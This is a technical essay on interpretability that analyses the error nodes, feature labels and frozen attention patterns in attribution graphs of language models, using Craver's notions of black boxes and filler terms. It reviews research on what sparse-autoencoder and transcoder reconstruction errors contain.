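The exact relation between the scores is easiest to see if we trace back from the output at random, choosing among the arrows into each node in proportion to their shares, until we reach a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability of ending at a token. Completeness is the proportion of steps, over many such trails, that don't land on an error node. Since a trail stops at the first error node it meets, it can contain at most one. If the average trail has $L$ steps, then

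$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{L} .$$

In the invented graph, four fifths of the trails have two steps and the rest have one, so $L$ is 1.8 and the formula again gives 0.78.

The replacement score is the better guide to how much of an answer we can trace back to the prompt. But it also depends on how finely the graph divides the computation. If one graph represents a process as a single feature and another represents it as three features in a row, the second has more places for errors to enter, even if its features are just as good.

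### Reported values

The most basic measure is the size of the error. The normalized error is 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these figures are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the MLP's output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

An error's size also doesn't determine its influence on an answer. By the formula for its arrows, an error affects a later feature only to the extent that it lies along the direction to which that feature responds, so a large error could have less influence than a small one. An average error can also mislead, because transcoders and autoencoders do worse on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary autoencoder that Der and colleagues trained on single tokens had an error of 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averages over whole turns.

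Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs of how an 18-layer model completes the sample prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". One graph was built with a cross-layer transcoder and the other with single-layer transcoders that have the same total number of features, 10 million. The cross-layer transcoder's graph is only slightly better by completeness score (0.80 versus 0.78) but far better by replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37).

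Path length accounts for most of this difference. If the published scores follow the definitions above, the average trail has about 2 steps in the cross-layer graph and about 2.9 in the single-layer one. If the single-layer graph's trails were as short as the cross-layer graph's, its replacement score would be about 0.57, close to the cross-layer graph's 0.61. In direct measurements on another prompt, the one about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from a token to the output was also shorter with the cross-layer transcoder (2.3 steps) than with single-layer ones (3.7 steps).

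The cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score is harder to interpret because the transcoder merges steps. If the original model performs those steps separately, part of the gain in the score comes from misdescribing the model.

Few comparable figures exist for other models. The average of 0.617 in *Cross-Layer TopK* is also a replacement score, and it is close to the 0.61 for the sample prompt. The error of 0.162 that Der and colleagues report for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is not comparable with the transcoders' 11.5 and 21.7 per cent, because it comes from an autoencoder that reconstructs the residual stream instead of imitating an MLP. Hanna and colleagues do not give a minimum score for a usable graph, but they warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes.

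Scores are also comparable only if researchers count the same things as unexplained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the replacement and completeness scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. These versions apply to a selected part of a graph, and only features that someone has placed in a group count as explained. A post on the same project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives averages of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two prompts about capital cities. Ameisen and colleagues also count pruned nodes as errors when they score the remaining graph.

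*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces influence in diffusion models, gives such omissions their own nodes. Tracing every feature back to its sources would take too long, so the method follows only the features with the most influence on the target and combines the rest into "truncation-error" nodes. The totals still add up, as they do with ordinary error nodes. But a truncation error consists of known features that researchers could trace with more computing time, whereas a reconstruction error is what no feature in the dictionary has captured.

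## Which parts of an attribution graph are black boxes or filler terms

An error node looks very much like what Craver calls a black box, but hardly anyone has made the comparison. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, come close. They apply his warning about incomplete mechanisms to interpretability in general, and complain that researchers often locate a neuron that affects a behaviour without specifying what the neuron does. In the post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, participants in an AI Safety Camp project call error nodes "black-box nodes", though apparently in the everyday sense of the phrase. Nobody seems to have argued in full that error nodes are black boxes in Craver's sense, so the following argument is a reconstruction from his text:

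1. A black box marks something that contributes to a phenomenon and that the description of the mechanism leaves unexplained.
2. Error nodes contribute to the model's output, and the graph leaves unexplained what they represent and how they arose.
3. The graph openly marks them as unexplained.
4. Error nodes are therefore black boxes, and a graph in which they have much influence is a mechanism sketch.

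The first premise follows Craver's own usage. The other two need qualifying.

Error nodes collectively contribute to the output. In the graph for "telephone", they supplied 39 per cent of the influence. But a particular error node may hardly affect any later feature. Such a node is an irrelevant detail, like the neuron's DNA in an explanation of the nerve impulse, and leaving it unexplained doesn't make the graph a sketch.

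The full graph also marks its error nodes clearly, but the simplified diagrams that most readers see do not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the circuits they highlight typically include only some of the graph's features and none of its error nodes, but someone who sees only the diagram cannot tell that the full graph has gaps.

### Objections to the comparison

In a diagram such as A → B → ? → C, the black box keeps the chain connected, because we know that B leads to C through something unknown. An error node has no incoming arrows, so the chain breaks there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the researchers cannot trace the refusal features back to the words that caused them.

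But the arrows into error nodes are missing because of a choice of method. Sparse feature circuits, which estimate influences from gradients, include them. *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines one such circuit, for choosing between singular and plural verbs in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Two of the circuit's strongest arrows lead into an error node at layer 24. Researchers could draw similar arrows in an attribution graph if they accepted estimates in place of exact values.

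Error nodes in attribution graphs are black boxes drawn without their inputs. They are worse than ordinary black boxes, which are only incomplete, because the arrows around an error node make part of the computation wrongly appear to start there.

Error nodes are better described as black boxes than as filler terms, because their labels don't name a role. Physiologists in 1965 used "channel" for whatever let ions through the membrane, while "error, layer 7, position 4" gives only a location. A black box doesn't need a name, since its place in the diagram can indicate what it does. An error node's outgoing arrows do this by showing which features it excites and inhibits. If an error node at "Dallas" excites the Texas features, a researcher might be tempted to label it "missing information about Texas". Leaving it unnamed is safer, because the label would turn a black box into a filler term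 by naming the effect without identifying the cause. The label would also suggest a single role, although one error vector may combine several unrelated contributions.

A more serious difference is that an error node depends on which transcoder is used. In the earlier example, the MLP produced (4, 1) and the transcoder produced (3, 2), so the error was (1, −1). A second transcoder that produced (4, 0) would have an error of (0, 1) for the same MLP on the same prompt. By contrast, biologists' black boxes seem to stand for something in the cell no matter who draws the diagram.

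Williams and colleagues partly answer this by criticizing the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They hold that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. What scientists leave unexplained often depends on how they divide up a system. Hodgkin and Huxley's leakage current, for example, was the current left over after they separated out those carried by sodium and potassium. If they had separated out a third ion, the leakage term would have covered less, but it would still have stood for real currents.

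This reply works when the error consists of output that the transcoder missed, but not when the transcoder adds something that the MLP never produced. In the example, the transcoder put 2 in the second entry where the MLP put 1, so the −1 in the error removes the excess. Nothing in the model corresponds to that correction. An error node may therefore be only partly a black box, with the rest correcting the transcoder's output, and the graph doesn't separate the two parts.

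*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the same worry about the graph as a whole. Interventions such as replacing Texas with California reduce this worry, because researchers measure the result in the original model. Some of the worry remains because the features being changed still belong to the transcoder.

The last objection is that nothing about an error node is unknown. Researchers have every number in the vector and every weight that produced it, and they can compute the error on any other prompt by running the model and the transcoder again. This should trouble Craver in particular, because he follows the philosopher James Woodward in valuing explanations for telling us what would happen if things were different. Anyone with the weights can compute that.

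But by Craver's rule, a black box must be replaced with something the field already understands. We can replace an error node with the formula $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, but this doesn't describe the node in terms that people understand, because the formula still depends on the MLP's unreadable neurons. Listing all the weights would not help either, for the same reason that Craver finds ideally complete descriptions unenlightening.

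The objection does point to a practical difference. Physiologists needed new experiments to find out what a channel was, whereas interpretability researchers already have all the data and need a better way to describe it.

The comparison holds despite these objections, though the dependence on the transcoder limits it. Influential error nodes are black boxes to the extent that they contain output the transcoder missed. They are not filler terms, but other parts of the graph may be.

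### What "activates" leaves out

Researchers usually describe an arrow as "activates", "promotes" or "inhibits". For example, Ameisen and colleagues give "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X" as a typical hypothesis. Craver lists both "activate" and "inhibit" as filler terms.

Words such as "activates" are much less empty in an attribution graph than they often are in neuroscience, because each stands for an exact number, the arrow's weight. If two features are at the same token position with no attention head between them, a researcher can replace "activates" with the calculation behind that weight, so the word meets Craver's condition for a harmless filler term.

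The weight on an arrow in an attribution graph measures the strength of an influence but doesn't identify the kind of operation it belongs to. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that diagrams of mechanisms typically show activities as labelled arrows. Attribution graphs have weights in place of those labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining an attribution graph from explaining the computation itself, which would require knowing the functional relationships between the nodes.

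Suppose two features each contribute 3 to a third feature, for a total input of 6. If the third feature's threshold is 5, it needs both contributions to become active, which is a logical "and". If its threshold is 2, either contribution is enough, which is a logical "or". The two arrows look the same in each case, and a reader would say "activates" for both cases.

Arrows between different token positions leave more unexplained, because they pass through attention heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The original graph for this prompt has arrows from features for "small" to features for "large", but they don't show the important step, which is whatever reverses the meaning. Without that step, the arrows hardly explain the answer, since "small" in a prompt usually shouldn't lead the model to output "large".

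Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced these arrows to a limited set of attention heads. The heads' activity depended partly on features for "opposite" at the position where the model was about to answer. When they suppressed those features, the model began to offer "petit" and French synonyms such as "faible". The label "promotes" had stood in for an operation that turns a concept into its opposite, at least on this prompt.

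In another of their examples, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Features at the word "banana" activated features for plausible properties in the first case and for discordant statements in the second. The banana features differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results. The difference arose because one set of attention heads carried the influence when the colour matched the fruit, and another set when it didn't. Both graphs would show the banana features activating other features, but not the comparison between fruit and colour that determined the answer.

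The word "activates" is therefore harmless when it describes a direct connection between two features, as long as readers don't take it to specify how several inputs combine. It becomes a problematic filler term when it stands in for an attention head whose operation determines the answer.

### Feature labels

Labels are easier to check for features near a model's input or output. An early feature may respond to one word, and a late one may raise the probability of a few specific tokens, so a list of those words or tokens can replace the label. These late features are usually labeled "say X", which describes their effect on the output quite accurately but is less accurate about when they are active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some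 of the prompts, presumably because it represented something narrower than its label.

Features in the middle layers are harder to label. Šekrst and Geld explain that researchers usually assess a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. A label can pass this test by describing something that merely correlates with what the feature responds to. Such a label may fail on different data. It may also be wrong about the feature's role in the mechanism, as happened with a feature for addition.

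Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with "95". Part of the graph shows how the model computes the last digit. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup feature because it works like an entry in an addition table. It activates a later feature for sums that end in 5, which also receives input from the lookup feature for 7 and 8. When the team first labelled the "_6 + _9" feature from ordinary passages of text, they mistook it for the "sum ends in 5" feature. The mistake was understandable because the text after the feature activated contained numbers ending in 5.

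The two labels predict the same thing for 36+59 and different things for 37+58, where only the feature for the sum should be active. The difference also matters for the mechanism. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two numbers being added. If $f(a,b)$ is the input when the numbers are $a$ and $b$, then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4),$$

because each side adds up the same four contributions. A feature for "sum is 5" would have to be active on both pairs on the left, so both inputs would have to exceed the threshold. At least one input on the right must then exceed it too, although those sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore recognize a sum in a single step from the separate numbers. The lookup features provide the necessary intermediate step. The original label would have removed that step from the explanation and given its job to a feature that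 could not do it.

"Sum ends in 5" was a false label rather than a filler term, since it made a definite claim. But it had the effect Craver fears from filler terms. Because it described the result of a process, the process itself seemed to need no further explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues discovered the mistake because they could plot when each feature was active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most subjects have too many possible cases to list, and the researchers wonder how much worse their labels must be for the many fine gradations of refusal features. They also say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when features are active.

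The replacement and completeness scores cannot reveal wrong labels, because they depend only on the arrows' weights. Shuffling all the labels in a graph would leave both scores unchanged.

An automated annotator may also accept a label without checking it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rates each graph from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, including whether the graph contains a hidden intermediate concept, such as Texas in the Dallas example. The model's instructions include descriptions of the most influential nodes, so its rating depends on how good those descriptions are. A mistaken label could easily lead it to report a step of reasoning that isn't there. By Craver's rule, labels are harmless as long as their users treat them as provisional, but this becomes harder to ensure each time a person or program builds on them.

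### The gap in frozen attention

Error nodes represent only what the transcoders fail to reproduce, and transcoders replace only the MLPs. The graph also leaves part of what attention does unexplained, and it doesn't mark this gap.

An attention head first compares a query, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with a key from each position up to and including that one. The more closely a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head then copies information from the positions it attends to. Attribution graphs trace the copying but treat the results of the comparison as fixed, so they show what information moved between two positions but not why it moved.

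This matters mainly when the choice of position is the interesting part of the answer. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has strong arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output. In effect, the graph explains the output by the presence of "Sally" in the prompt, but not why the model chose "Sally" over "visiting" or "sad", which were also there. The missing explanation is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, and the prompt has just reached "Aunt" again. Researchers call this pattern induction, and had already explained it in small models by other methods. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are a step backwards in this respect.

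The multiple-choice example is worse because the missing part is harder to guess. A user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, which is what we wanted to learn. If the user had put 1945 under (C), the graph would presumably have traced "C" to the letter "C", again without showing why the model chose that letter.

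A better transcoder would not help. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs can perform induction. It needs no transcoders, so it has no reconstruction errors and its graph has no error nodes. Every path back from the output must end at a token, so the graph for "Aunt Sally" would have replacement and completeness scores of 1 and still not explain how the model predicted "Sally". The same would be true of the multiple-choice graph if Haiku's transcoders were perfect.

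The usual interventions would not reveal the problem either. When Ameisen and colleagues suppress features to check a graph, they keep the attention patterns from the original prompt, so both the graph and the test leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. In one of their prompts, the model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they think it probably acted mainly through attention.

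Inactive features are another unmarked gap. The model has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognizes a familiar name. A full explanation of why it answers a question about Michael Jordan would include the fact that these features are inactive, but a graph normally contains only active ones. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", for whom the features stayed on. Leaving out an inactive feature doesn't lower the scores, because it contributes nothing to any sum in the graph.

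### Later work on attention

Researchers have since filled part of the gap in attention. The question, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) puts it, is "why did the model attend to this token?" Kamath and colleagues answer it by splitting up the score that a head gives to a pair of positions. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the position asking and the position asked about, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head, then the score is

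$$s = x_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,x_k .$$

A sparse autoencoder expresses each residual stream as a sum of features, a constant bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $e$:

$$x_q=\sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k=\sum_j a_j d_j + b + e_k ,$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction. Multiplying these out splits the score exactly into contributions from pairs, with one member of each pair from each position. Researchers can then list the pairs in order of size and read the labels.

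They also need to know which heads matter for a given arrow, which is difficult with transcoders because an influence can pass through a different combination of heads at every layer. With ten heads per layer, a path across five layers can go through any of the ten heads or bypass them at each layer, which makes 161,051 combinations even if we ignore the choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer, but arrows through the MLPs are then no longer exact. They also tried two methods that add features for the attention layers, but found that errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the results.

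For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found that the model predicts the second "Sally" in two stages. First, certain attention heads bring to the first "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, while leaving the features in place elsewhere. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

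For the multiple-choice question, the team found heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. The model's answer changed when they suppressed these features on the 1945 option and added them to another. This explains how the model got from knowing the right option to naming its letter, but not how it recognized 1945 as correct. The team tried to trace the "correct answer" features back further, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

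The method therefore marks part of a gap that was previously unmarked. Each position contributes features, a bias and an error, so the score for a pair of positions has nine kinds of term, five of which involve an error. These five are black boxes of the familiar type, and a researcher can see how large they are.

Other omissions are not marked. An attention head converts its scores into proportions that add up to one, so it may attend to a position mainly because the alternatives scored low. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for those alternatives but must look through them by hand. They also do not explain how the model uses word order, which would matter if a prompt mentioned two aunts.

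The number of pairs may also be a problem, since a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because most interactions in the head it examined were close to zero and one pair was much stronger than any other. But a single pair is not always enough. In an example with an aunt called Mary Sue, Kamath and colleagues found one interaction that matched "Mary" with the word after "Mary", and a separate one that matched names of aunts and uncles. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which describes heads by rules with one feature at each position, acknowledges the same difficulty and adds that the features that determine where a head attends may differ from those whose information it copies.

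Several other methods address the same question. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that fewer heads matter, then identifies the features at two positions that make a head connect them. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, which lets them treat attention and MLPs the same way. They found interpretable components that span several heads, though so far only in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method also leaves a remainder, the Δ-component, which they add so that the parts sum to the original weights.

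The table lists the gaps in a standard attribution graph, before any of these additions. "Scores" means the replacement and completeness scores.

| Element of the graph | Kind of gap | Marked in the graph? | Do the scores register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential error node | Black box, possibly mixed with corrections to the transcoder | Yes, but often missing from simplified diagrams | Yes |
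| Pruned feature | Known detail left out | No | Yes, if researchers score the pruned graph |
| Arrow between features at one position | Strength given, but not how inputs combine | No | No |
| Arrow through attention heads | Filler term if the heads' operation decides the answer | No | No |
| Feature label | Filler term if too vague; otherwise possibly false | No | No |
| Frozen attention pattern | Missing activity: why the model attended there | No | No |
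| Inactive feature | Missing part: what the model suppressed | No | No |

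## What the reconstruction error contains

By Craver's rule, an error node is a harmless placeholder only if it stands for something in the model that researchers could eventually find. Any part of the error that only corrects the transcoder's mistakes does not qualify, because a better transcoder would remove it without revealing anything new in the model. Whether error nodes are harmless placeholders therefore depends on what reconstruction errors contain. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, and only some of it applies to transcoders.

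### Three candidates

An error may contain features that the substitute hasn't learned. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, could list every London borough when asked, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites this case as a sign that the model has many more features than researchers have found. When the model represents a borough for which the autoencoder has no feature, whatever distinguishes that borough presumably ends up in the error.

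An error may also contain structure that a short list of features cannot express. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives two examples. A vector may have a dense component, spread over too many directions for a few features to reproduce. Or the model may represent something along a curve, as one model does with character counts, and straight feature directions can only approximate a curve piece by piece.

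Finally, the method may introduce errors of its own. An autoencoder may find the right feature but activate it too weakly, a known effect of penalizing the size of activations, or it may learn a slightly wrong direction for the feature.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the error as a sum of these three parts. Suppose a vector $x$ contains $n$ features with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part $D(x)$. The autoencoder has learned imperfect versions, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$, of the $m$ most common features. Then

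$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i-\hat{w}_i\hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} .$$

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can calculate these terms separately. Engels and his co-authors looked for an indirect way to tell them apart.

### Linear and nonlinear error

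Missing features tend to leave an error that is a linear function of the original vector, while introduced error tends to be nonlinear. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two features in a vector $(a, b)$. If an autoencoder has learned only the first feature, its error is $(0, b)$, which one fixed matrix can calculate from the vector for every input. If it has learned both features but ignores the first whenever its strength is below 1, the error is $(0.9, 0)$ when $a$ is 0.9 and zero when $a$ is 1.1, a jump that no matrix can reproduce.

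Engels and colleagues used public collections of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 (the 2B and 9B versions) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 positions, where reconstruction is easier. This gave them about 247,000 vectors. They fitted linear predictors of the error on 150,000 of these vectors and tested the predictors on the rest.

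The size of the error was very predictable. In most layers, a linear function of the original vector explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Predicting the whole error vector was harder, with 15 to 72 per cent of the variance explained. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but this does not fully explain why the error vector could be predicted. If the predictor had only been correcting for length, the predicted error would have pointed the same way as the original vector, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

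The linear part of the error shrank as autoencoders got wider, which would be expected if it contained missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the original vector's variance however many features the autoencoder had, as long as the number active at once stayed the same. It fell when more features could be active at once. In some other layers it seemed to fall with width, but there were too few autoencoders to be sure.

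Wider autoencoders also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. The researchers think this is because dense structure and introduced error change little with width and make up most of the error once a dictionary is large.

They proposed that the linear part consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. To test this on vectors with known features, they treated an autoencoder's own outputs as real vectors. They deleted features from its dictionary, added noise to the inputs to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the outputs to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error, based on the split, correlated with the amounts of noise they had added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

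The same check failed on vectors built from random directions, where the nonlinear part varied with the number of deleted features even when the researchers added no noise. The split is therefore reliable only if the features autoencoders miss are arranged much like the ones they find.

### Testing the two parts

The first follow-up test used the error's squared length. A feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared length when it is on, which equals $s$ times its activation. If a vector is a sum of such features in nearly perpendicular directions, its squared length should be an almost linear function of the vector. Engels and colleagues found that this was very nearly true of the original vectors, but notably less true of the nonlinear error than of the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

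They then trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a 16,000-feature autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two parts were about equal in size. The new autoencoders left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 per cent for the nonlinear part. A language model was also about five percentage points more accurate at predicting when features from the linear part would be active than it was for features from the nonlinear part.

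These differences are in the expected direction but small. An autoencoder could reproduce about 41 per cent of the nonlinear half, with features that were almost as easy to describe. That result doesn't prove that the nonlinear half contains missing features. If the original autoencoder activates a known feature too weakly, the shortfall lies along that feature's direction, and a second autoencoder could learn the same feature again.

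To test whether both parts affect the model's predictions, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus only one part of the error. Each part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error, then correcting that error matters as much for the predictions as restoring the missing features. An error node's influence on an answer would therefore not show whether the node contains missing features or corrections.

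They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping an autoencoder's features but searching for the best activations separately for each input. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so badly chosen activations cannot be its main source. The case for calling the nonlinear part an artefact is weakest here, because it could come from structure in the model that features don't express, as well as from inaccurate directions or the limit on active features.

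Training on different text gives much better evidence about the linear part. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size, and less of their remaining error was linear. By the researchers' measure, the nonlinear part did not shrink. The new features included one for infectious mononucleosis, while the general-purpose features active on medical text included one for the word "often". The comparison favours the medical autoencoders because the team trained and tested them on the same kind of text, but it shows that some of the general-purpose autoencoders' error contained features that researchers could find and name.

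### Errors compared with random changes

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had found that autoencoders' errors seemed to affect a model far more than their size would suggest. He replaced the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 small with reconstructions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, he moved the original vector by the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and ruled out the possibility that they had this effect because the reconstructed vectors were shorter than the originals.

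The comparison with random directions turned out to be unfair. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that real activation vectors sit on a kind of plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. It also found that completely random directions have unusually little effect, because real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly changes things the model barely uses.

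Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's experiment but compared the reconstruction errors with more realistic changes. One kind was the difference between two real vectors from unrelated text, and the other was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Compared with these, the reconstruction errors no longer had an unusually large effect. At layer 6 the effects were nearly equal, but they matched less closely at some other layers.

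This result removes a reason for alarm, but it doesn't show what the errors contain. If real vectors are sums of features, the difference between two of them is also a sum of features, and errors made of missing features should have a similar effect. But the random vectors, which weren't built from features, had almost the same effect as the real ones, so any error with realistic statistics might pass this test.

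*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial vectors made by combining autoencoder features with realistic frequencies and angles. Matching these properties brought the model's response closer to its response to real vectors, but the plateaus, where small changes to a vector barely affect the output, were less pronounced. Real vectors may therefore contain something besides a list of features, or the artificial ones may have combined features in ways that the model never does.

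### Errors in transcoders

The distinction between linear and nonlinear error does not transfer directly to transcoders. A feature missing from a transcoder would typically contribute to the MLP's output only when the input crossed a threshold, so its contribution would be nonlinear in the input without being an artefact. The contribution could still be linear in the MLP's output, and the equivalent test would therefore try to predict the error from that output. Engels and colleagues studied only autoencoders, so their percentages are weak evidence about the errors in an attribution graph.

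Part of a transcoder's error is linear in the input for another reason, which is that an MLP does some of its work in much the same way as a single matrix would. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) examines "skip" transcoders, which add a matrix leading straight from the input to the output:

$$\hat{y} = \text{TC}(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), adding the matrix improves reconstruction without lowering the features' interpretability scores. The matrix reproduces some of the MLP's actual output, so this part of the error was a placeholder for something in the model. In an attribution graph, researchers could trace influence through the matrix exactly, as they do through frozen attention, so this part would have a visible source. They would know the strength of the influence but have no features to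 label.

Transcoders also introduce errors of their own, even in ideal conditions. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built a small language model whose MLPs already have the form of a transcoder. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active contribute to the output at each token. They then trained a transcoder with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, to copy one of these MLPs. The transcoder could have copied the MLP almost perfectly, so its errors cannot be explained by structure it was unable to express.

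The transcoder still had a normalized error of 1 per cent, and its features were less accurate than one would expect from this figure. On average, a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that of the closest feature, where 1 would be a perfect match. An autoencoder trained on the same MLP's output did worse, with an error of 3.8 per cent and a similarity of 0.47. Since the MLP was the same, the extra error came from the autoencoder. An error of 1 per cent is small compared with the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but copying a commercial model's MLPs is much harder, and training may go wrong more often.

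The most direct evidence of introduced error comes from autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed one feature at a time from small models in Pythia, a family of open research models. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, the removal changed which features the autoencoder at the next layer selected. A feature that enters the selection jumps from zero to a value well above it, even if the model's vector has barely changed. The change in the reconstruction from features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times the change in the model's vector, and the reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. For an autoencoder that keeps every positive feature, the ratio was 0.045. The excess therefore comes from the selection rule and doesn't correspond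 to anything in the model.

Li did not test transcoders, but the ones behind the Dallas graph probably have the same problem. They also use JumpReLU, so the activation of a feature with a threshold of 2 jumps from zero to just over 2 as soon as its input crosses the threshold. The real MLP's output need not change so abruptly, and the error includes any difference.

The effect matters when researchers hold errors constant during an intervention, because the cancellation cannot happen. In a test on subject–verb agreement, Li predicted which features would enter and leave, put the new features into the model and kept the old error. The resulting prediction of the model's preference between verb forms was off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.237 when assuming no change.

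### Unusual inputs

Reconstruction errors often grow when the input is unlike the text used to train the substitute, as in the graph for the request in scrambled spelling. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this with typos in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained both a small version of GPT-2 and its autoencoders on children's stories without typos. When every word had a typo, the autoencoder for layer 6 used nearly 30 per cent more features than for clean text. Reconstruction error also often rose.

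The team concludes that unusual inputs make the model itself infer spurious concepts. This has some support, since typos in 5 per cent of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. But in the experiment with stories, the autoencoder had not been trained on typos either, so it might activate the wrong features for a vector that the model handles quite well. The extra error could then be introduced error, or it could come from features for misspelled words that the autoencoder could not have learned.

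One way to test whether the error on unusual inputs comes from missing features is to train the substitute on those inputs. O'Neill and colleagues recount that autoencoders trained on ordinary text had no features for a chat model's refusals, but autoencoders trained on conversations did. Suresh and colleagues did not examine transcoders, and nobody yet knows whether training a transcoder on scrambled words would turn the error nodes into features.

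### Placeholder or artefact

For autoencoders it is possible to make a rough estimate. Shi and colleagues quote a curve from the study of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of variance at layer 20 depends on the number of features $d$:

$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317} .$$

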